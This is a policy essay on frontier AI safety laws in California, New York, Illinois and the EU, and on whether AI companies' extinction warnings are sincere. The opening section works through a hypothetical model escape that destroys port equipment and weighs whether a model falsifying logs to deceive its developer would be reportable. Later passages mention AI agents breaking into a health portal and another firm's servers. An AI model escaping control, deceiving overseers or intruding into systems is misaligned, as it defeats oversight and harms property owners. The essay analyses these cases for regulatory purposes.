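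3. Loss of control that causes death or injury. Again, nobody was hurt.
4. A model that deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The state's best argument is the fourth category, which depends on whether the agent deceived its developer, regardless of the damage. The developer probably has to report the incident if the agent falsified its logs, but may not have to if the agent simply used access that had been left unsecured. A model that openly ruins $400 million worth of equipment might therefore not be reportable, even though one that lies to its developer can be reportable without breaking anything.

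SB 53 is inconsistent about what counts as a critical safety incident. Under its whistleblower protections, copying a model's files without permission counts if it leads to property damage, but under its reporting rules for companies, it counts only if somebody is hurt.

If the developer had broken its own safety framework, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation, or 0.25% of the damage. The port could still sue under ordinary law.

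European law is simpler. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, "serious harm to property or the environment" counts as a serious incident, whatever the monetary value of the damage. The model is far above the computing threshold, so the developer would have to tell the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. It would also have had to assess and reduce the risk beforehand. The Act allows fines on developers of such models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the limit would be $600 million.

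If the model had escaped during testing, months before its release, the European position would be weaker, because the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. California's law would be relatively stronger in this case because it covers internal use, and large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of the risk from that use, normally every three months. But the same four categories would still determine whether an incident is reportable.

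The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 also began during a test, and it is not obvious that either law required OpenAI to report it.

### Three states, one definition

New York and Illinois have copied California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. Their laws differ mainly in how quickly developers must report, what fines they might face and who checks them.

| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
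|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Harm that counts | No figure | Over 50 people or $1 billion | Same | Same |
| Deadline for incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | From 2028 |
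| Duties begin | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, frameworks from 2028 |

New York's legislature originally passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and required annual safety reviews, according to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the amendments, which cut the maximum fines by 90%, on 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026).

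Unlike California's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. This requirement resembles the licence Sam Altman asked for in 2023, but the statement lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer does not have to show that its model is safe.

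Illinois went further by requiring independent audits from January 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the audit requirement as the main difference from the two earlier laws. A draft of California's bill had also included audits, starting in 2030 to give a profession of AI auditors time to develop, but the final law left them out.

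The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is fairly careful about auditors' independence. Auditors and developers may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result. Auditors can see unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the act. They then write a report, and the developer must publish a copy within 30 days, with redactions to protect trade secrets and security. State officials who ask for the report are also entitled only to a redacted copy.

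The auditor mainly assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which among other things requires developers to follow their own frameworks. A developer that wrote a weak framework and followed it would pass. The audits will also come late. Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that it had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, almost fourteen months before anyone in Illinois can demand an audit.

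In all three states, a large developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law. This gives voluntary commitments some force without requiring legislators to write technical rules. But the developer writes the framework and can change it at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The arrangement also discourages ambitious promises, because a company that promises to pause under certain conditions risks a fine if it doesn't, but risks very little if it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic adopted those words in February 2026, a month after California's law took effect. The law may have influenced the change, but Anthropic gave other reasons, and the timing alone doesn't prove a connection.

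The public will not see most of what companies report, because all three states exempt incident reports from their freedom of information laws. California is due to publish anonymised summaries from January 2027.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 53 was California's second attempt. The first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024. Bareis and colleagues describe it as proposing an oversight board, mandatory safety testing and legal liability for large companies. It would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. Its damage threshold was $500 million, half of SB 53's, so the $400 million escape would have fallen below both.

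California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of where people used a model. But he said that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Newsom's argument about size was reasonable, but a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers models according to the computing power used to train them. Its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law demands less than SB 1047, which would have made developers build in a way to shut models down and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe. SB 53 requires them to explain what they do, keep to it and report certain failures. Newsom appointed a group of experts after the veto,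 and the new law follows their advice on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers.

Bareis and colleagues report the criticism that bills like SB 1047 pull the American debate towards speculative threats and away from present harms. They quote the bill's concern with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist" as an example of alarmism. That is a strange complaint about a safety law, because the best time to write one is before the product exists. The bill also didn't stop California from dealing with present harms. In the weeks before he vetoed it, Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills, including several on deepfakes.

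### The federal gap

Since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, no federal law has required frontier developers to test their models for catastrophic risks or report on them. Pritzker said at his signing ceremony that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to the Springfield Business Journal.

Under all three state laws, a developer can meet the duty to report incidents by following an equivalent federal rule, once state officials have approved it. No such federal rule exists yet. Instead, as IAPP reports, the White House issued an executive order in late 2025 that sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding.

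So the rules for most of the world's leading developers come from a few state legislatures. The three laws share a definition, and a company can write one framework for all of them, which limits the confusion. But a state can do little about a developer in Shenzhen, and it has no intelligence service to check whether a company's account of its own models is true.

### What the EU postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, postponing a large part of it. Duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls medical devices, will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards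 and of the national bodies that were supposed to check compliance.

"High-risk" and "systemic risk" are separate categories in the act, and the delay applies only to the first. The rules for the most capable general models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. The amendment left the computing threshold at 10^25.

Lawmakers strengthened the AI Office in the same amendment. They gave it sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For those systems, it can now inspect business premises in the EU, seal records, demand explanations from staff and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover or income. Under the amendment, the office should also have adequate resources, but that depends on later budgets.

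Late standards adequately explain why the rules on present harms were delayed, though critics of extinction talk might find it galling that those were the rules affected. Detailed rules for thousands of products, each with its own engineers and inspectors, take longer to write than a short list of duties for what the European Commission calls "a handful of companies".

### Caution or neglect?

Laws may lag behind governments' statements because governments are being careful with a technology they don't understand, or because they have failed to deal with a danger they described themselves.

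There is a good case for legislating cautiously. A frontier AI law passed in 2016 would probably have been a bad one. Nobody then had much reason to regulate models by computing power, because most of the evidence that larger training runs reliably produce more capable models came later. Safety frameworks did not exist until 2023. Californian legislators could require them in 2025 because developers had already tried them out, and the findings in SB 53 call them "an industry best practice". The EU's late standards also show the risk of setting deadlines for technical work that nobody has done.

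Uncertainty justifies the delay for some duties much better than for others. It is a decent reason not to ban a technology, but a poor reason not to ask its developers what has gone wrong. Lawmakers did not need to know how a superintelligence would work to require incident reports, protect whistleblowers and ban false statements about safety. Governments have had similar rules for aircraft and medicines for decades. Such rules also produce information, which governments most need when they are uncertain.

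The best reply is that these duties are harder to write than they look. A reporting law has to define an incident, and California's definition might miss an escape that costs $400 million, even though its drafters had years of research to draw on. A definition written in 2017 would surely have been worse, and developers would have had almost nothing to report. Both points are true, but a reporting rule is a small burden when there is little to report, and officials could have improved the definition as the first odd cases came in. Instead, California will publish its first summary after a year in which AI agents had already broken into a health portal and another company's servers.

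Neither neglect nor deliberate choice explains every government's inaction. In Washington, officials dropped a reporting requirement, and the Trump administration openly dismisses existential risk. That is a decision on the merits, and critics should address the reasons for it. Neglect better describes Congress, which heard Altman ask for regulation in 2023 and has not passed even a reporting rule.

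Britain is the hardest case to judge. Its governments have not ignored the danger, since they have funded one of the best testing institutes anywhere. They could also argue that companies cooperate more freely with scientists than with regulators. But the institute can examine only what developers choose to show it. At any time since 2021, ministers could have proposed a duty to report serious incidents, which would not have required them to settle how likely a catastrophe was.

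## Were the developers' warnings sincere, strategic or both?

Much of what governments say about extreme AI risk comes from the companies they would have to regulate. Rishi Sunak cited the developers' own fears as a reason to act in 2023, and Andy Burnham relied partly on conversations with people at the labs in 2026. The companies' motives affect how far officials should trust their account of the danger, and even more how far officials should trust the remedies they prefer, but those motives don't show whether the danger is real.

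Three explanations are common, and people can check what each one predicts:

- The companies mean what they say. They should then have given the warnings before they had anything to sell, said much the same in private, and sometimes lost money by acting on them.
- They want regulatory capture. They should then back rules that burden their rivals more than themselves.
- They want a distraction. Attention to extinction should then reduce attention to the harms AI already does.

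More than one of these can be true of the same company. A company could also try to distract people and fail.

### The critics' case

Kayser-Bril compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research, a tactic other industries copied. In his view, AI executives use a new tactic. They talk up future dangers so that discrimination and deepfakes look minor and only the makers of AI seem able to control it. He points out that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe.

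A writer in *Undark* argues more simply that warning of a hypothetical threat takes "far less sacrifice" than dealing with present harms. The editors of *Nature* wrote in 2023 that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", in an editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public discusses risk.

The argument that executives gave up nothing by signing a sentence about extinction is a good one, but Kayser-Bril's main example is weaker. He says that executives including Elon Musk called for a moratorium in March 2023 and that none kept to it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed the letter calling for it, so they broke no promise. The example does fit Musk, who registered a new AI company, xAI, that same month.

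Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare three stories about AI risk by analysing one text for each. In MIRI's *The Problem*, AI may wipe people out. In the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, AI will bring abundance if governments don't obstruct it. The third text, the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute that Timnit Gebru founded, is about present harms such as surveillance and exploited labour. They asked what future each text imagines, who gains and loses in it, what part science plays, and how much people can still change. They argue that each story makes the future sound fixed, and so narrows the policies that governments consider.

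Three texts can illustrate an argument but cannot show how common or influential a story is, and none of these came from a leading lab. MIRI accuses the labs of not taking the problem seriously. Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, has the most obvious financial interest of the three, and he treats fear and regulation as the enemy. In this small sample, the investor dismisses the danger and a non-profit warns of it, roughly the opposite of what Kayser-Bril's theory predicts.

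### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

Musk sued OpenAI for more than $130 billion over its change from a charity into a business. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, which ended the case before jurors weighed the merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. PBS reported that Musk promised to appeal. The lawsuit made public years of the founders' private emails and notes.

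Sam Altman's fears about AI came before OpenAI's products. In February 2015, ten months before he announced the lab, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That June he told Musk by email that safety should be "a first-class requirement" of the lab they were planning. He also suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the lab was under way, when he could publish it with a message about the constraints the world needed. He may have believed what the letter said, but he chose its timing for tactical reasons.

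Emails to Musk are also weaker evidence of belief than they look. Musk already feared AI and was about to pay for the lab, so anyone who wanted his money had a reason to sound worried.

An email from September 2017 is stronger evidence of sincerity. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk the company structure he wanted could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They risked losing their largest source of money by saying so, and within minutes Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

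Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, quotes Brockman's private notes from the same month, where he wrote that this was the only chance to "get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He and Sutskever had also admitted in their email to Musk that the prospect of financial return had been driving their decisions. Brockman seems to have both feared an AGI dictatorship and wanted a billion dollars, and either motive would have led him to refuse Musk's terms.

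After Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit, Brockman wrote in November 2017 that if they turned it into a business three months later, "then it was a lie". The following January he emailed Musk that "the moral high ground" was OpenAI's "biggest tool", and listed what they had to do to keep it. The list included putting more effort into the problem of controlling AI, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". This email is the best evidence of motive because Brockman gives both a strategic and a sincere reason for safety work.

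Musk's private statements also match his public ones. In February 2023 he apologised to Altman by text message for any hurt he had caused, but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake". His conduct does not match these statements. By March 2023 he had his own AI company, and in 2026 the Future of Life Institute's graders gave it an F for existential safety.

The lawsuit opened only OpenAI's files, so it is unclear whether notes by the founders of Anthropic or Google DeepMind would show nobler motives than Brockman's.

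### What the companies lobbied for

In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in Brussels. They were worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk", which would bring strict legal duties. That September, the company sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. In the paper, OpenAI also described its safeguards as "industry-leading". Perrigo (2023) obtained the paper through freedom of information requests and reported on it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 placed lighter duties on general-purpose systems and left out an amendment that OpenAI had opposed.

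OpenAI told Perrigo that policymakers had asked for the paper and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now was unimpressed and summed up the company's message as "trust us to self-regulate".

Microsoft and Google had argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that put a general model to a risky use, which are often smaller than the model's developer. That fits the prediction about capture fairly well, since it shifts costs onto others. But the companies supported their argument by citing the benefits of AI and their own good practice, as companies in most industries do, and did not need to mention extinction. They got much of what they wanted.

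Regulatory capture is a poor explanation for what happened to California's SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that published the extinction statement, helped to draft the bill, according to Bareis and colleagues. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so nearly all the burden would have fallen on the leading companies rather than start-ups. A company that wanted to use safety rules to keep out competitors might have been expected to support such a bill. OpenAI opposed it in an August 2024 letter, in which its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, argued that such rules should be federal and warned that engineers would leave the state. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Musk supported it. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After lawmakers adopted many of them, it told Governor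 Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs.

Meta's leaders never signed the statement on extinction, and its research chief mocked the idea that AI could cause it, yet the company lobbied against SB 1047 much as OpenAI did. Companies may resist an expensive law whether or not their executives fear extinction, so opposition to one is weak evidence of what those executives believe.

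David Sacks, the White House adviser, has been the loudest in alleging regulatory capture. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and a year later he used the same term against Dario Amodei's legislative plan. Amodei replied in 2025 that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from most of its requirements. Two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, put forward a federal draft in June 2026 that uses the same figure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

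That is a good answer about start-ups, but not about middle-sized rivals. If complying with a law costs $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue and 0.1% for one with $20 billion. The leaders may pay even less if the law requires what they already do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while milder ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Incumbents can gain from such laws even if they did not exaggerate the risks.

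The leading companies also disagree too much for a joint scheme to be likely. A Massachusetts bill would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months to look for catastrophic risks. Anthropic supported it, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that the two companies backed opposing Illinois bills on who should be liable for an AI catastrophe.

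In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour safety rules. Its main opponent, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million on candidates who want lighter rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among the donors to Leading the Future.

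A sincere company would be willing to spend money as Anthropic has. A cynic could reply that Anthropic already publishes frequent risk reports and pays for outside review, so a legal duty to hire evaluators would burden it less than it would burden a rival that does neither. Both could be true, and the merits of the Massachusetts bill don't depend on Anthropic's motives.

### The bill that Anthropic wrote

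In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Labs could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the result. The draft would also override some state laws.

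Anthropic took the numbers in its draft from California's SB 53, where they define the dangers that a developer must plan for, and used them to limit when the government may step in. The word "imminent" limits intervention much further. Suppose evaluators find that a model would probably enable a few amateurs to make a pathogen within two years. A court could easily decide that this harm is foreseeable but not imminent, and the model would stay on sale. Anthropic had held itself to a far stricter standard in May 2025, when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 merely because it could not rule out that the model would give that kind of help.

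Anthropic's draft AI bill infuriated safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. He thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. The company had a stake in how hard it is to stop a model legally, since the government had ordered it to suspend two of its own in June.

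Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft bill did not include everything the company wanted, partly because its ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply and accepts that nobody opens with an ideal bill, but objects that a company's draft still shows lawmakers what the company would settle for. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

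The critics are right about the substance. In November Amodei publicly asked for government power to block risky training, which is hard to reconcile with the draft his staff had been circulating weeks earlier. But the draft is poor evidence of capture in Sacks's sense, because it would have eased the rules for OpenAI and Google as much as for Anthropic. It looks more like an ordinary attempt by a large company to replace several state laws with one mild national law.

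### What investors and colleagues heard

Investors can sue a company that misleads them, so its stock-market filings should be a better guide to its views than its speeches. Saeri and colleagues found that the listed AI developers they studied acknowledged discrimination in their filings far more often than misalignment. A company that wanted to use future harms to distract from present ones would do the reverse. But the sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which have issued most of the warnings.

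In November 2026, Anthropic told investors about a danger it had warned of in public, disclosing that it had crossed its automation threshold. But lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of so that nobody can complain later. An investor could also read the disclosure as good news, because a company whose AI does much of its research may pull ahead of its rivals.

Employees know more than investors do, and some at Anthropic and OpenAI have voiced concern. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, personally estimated the risk of extinction within ten years at more than 10%, though he considered current models low-risk.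 By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when it needed to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra gives that reply some support.

The fear inside these companies is real, at least among safety staff. People who had invented a danger to sell software would not talk like this to each other or give up their jobs over it. But Coxon and Robinson left because they thought their employers were not responding to the danger well enough, and a company can employ hundreds of frightened people and still be run for growth. Two resignations are also a small and unrepresentative sample, since the most worried people are the most likely to leave.

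### Does fear of extinction crowd out other fears?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely those outcomes were or how much they would matter.

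The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. Ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, though the June rise could be chance. Those ratings should have fallen if worry about one danger displaced worry about another. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

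One result from the May experiment did suggest a distraction effect. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and when researchers test that many, some results will look striking by chance. After they corrected for this, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 limit for significance. The larger experiment in June found a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The reported P value implies that the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect therefore remains possible, but one as large as May's looks unlikely.

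Hoes's wording is more careful than the study's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

These experiments cannot show how years of coverage affect people, and they did not study legislators. Survey respondents can give every danger the highest rating, but a legislative committee has to divide limited hearing time among them. Critics such as Kayser-Bril worry mainly about how that time is divided. To test the charge properly, researchers would have to count hearings, bills and staff before and after the warnings of 2023.

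Governments' actions give only modest support to the charge that warnings about extinction distract from present harms. Ursula von der Leyen's speech on extinction also urged Parliament to finish the AI Act, though Kayser-Bril says she pushed to weaken the act a few months later. California was still passing laws on deepfakes while Newsom considered SB 1047. When American and British officials talked less about extinction in 2025, they also turned away from misinformation and bias, but party politics explains much of that change, so it is limited evidence against the charge.

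### Company by company

| Company | Warned before it had much to sell? | Private statements match? | Acted at a cost? | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Partly, mixed with money | Yes, shelved a model | Mostly against strict rules |
| Anthropic | Yes, through its founders' earlier work | Not known | Yes, delayed training and funded a campaign | For several state rules, but with a weak federal draft |
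| Google DeepMind | Yes | Not known | No clear example | Google opposed strict rules |
| xAI | Yes, through Musk | Yes | No clear example | Musk backed SB 1047 |
| Meta | Its leaders gave no such warning | Does not apply | Does not apply | Opposed SB 1047 |

The prediction about early warnings has the most support and holds for all four companies whose leaders gave them. Shane Legg and Altman expressed worry when they had nothing to sell, so they were probably not promoting a product. The prediction about cost holds for Anthropic and OpenAI, mostly in 2026, and has the least support for xAI.

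Regulatory capture fits parts of the record, such as the attempt to shift European duties onto other companies, but the leading developers have more often fought rules that would bind them than promoted rules that would bind their rivals. Anthropic is the main exception, and the state rules it supported would have applied to Anthropic too. Of the three explanations, distraction has the least support as a description of what the warnings achieved, and nobody has shown that executives intended it.

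A sincere warning can still be useful to the company that gives it. Fear of AI helped Altman win Musk's money for OpenAI, and helped Anthropic attract researchers and customers who wanted a careful supplier. It also gave both companies a reason to build the AI they feared before someone worse did. This makes it hard for officials to judge what companies tell them, because a company may be honest about a danger while proposing a remedy that serves its own interests, often in the same document. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, listed a model escaping its developer's control among the few dangers grave enough to justify blocking the model, but required the government to show that the escape was imminent.
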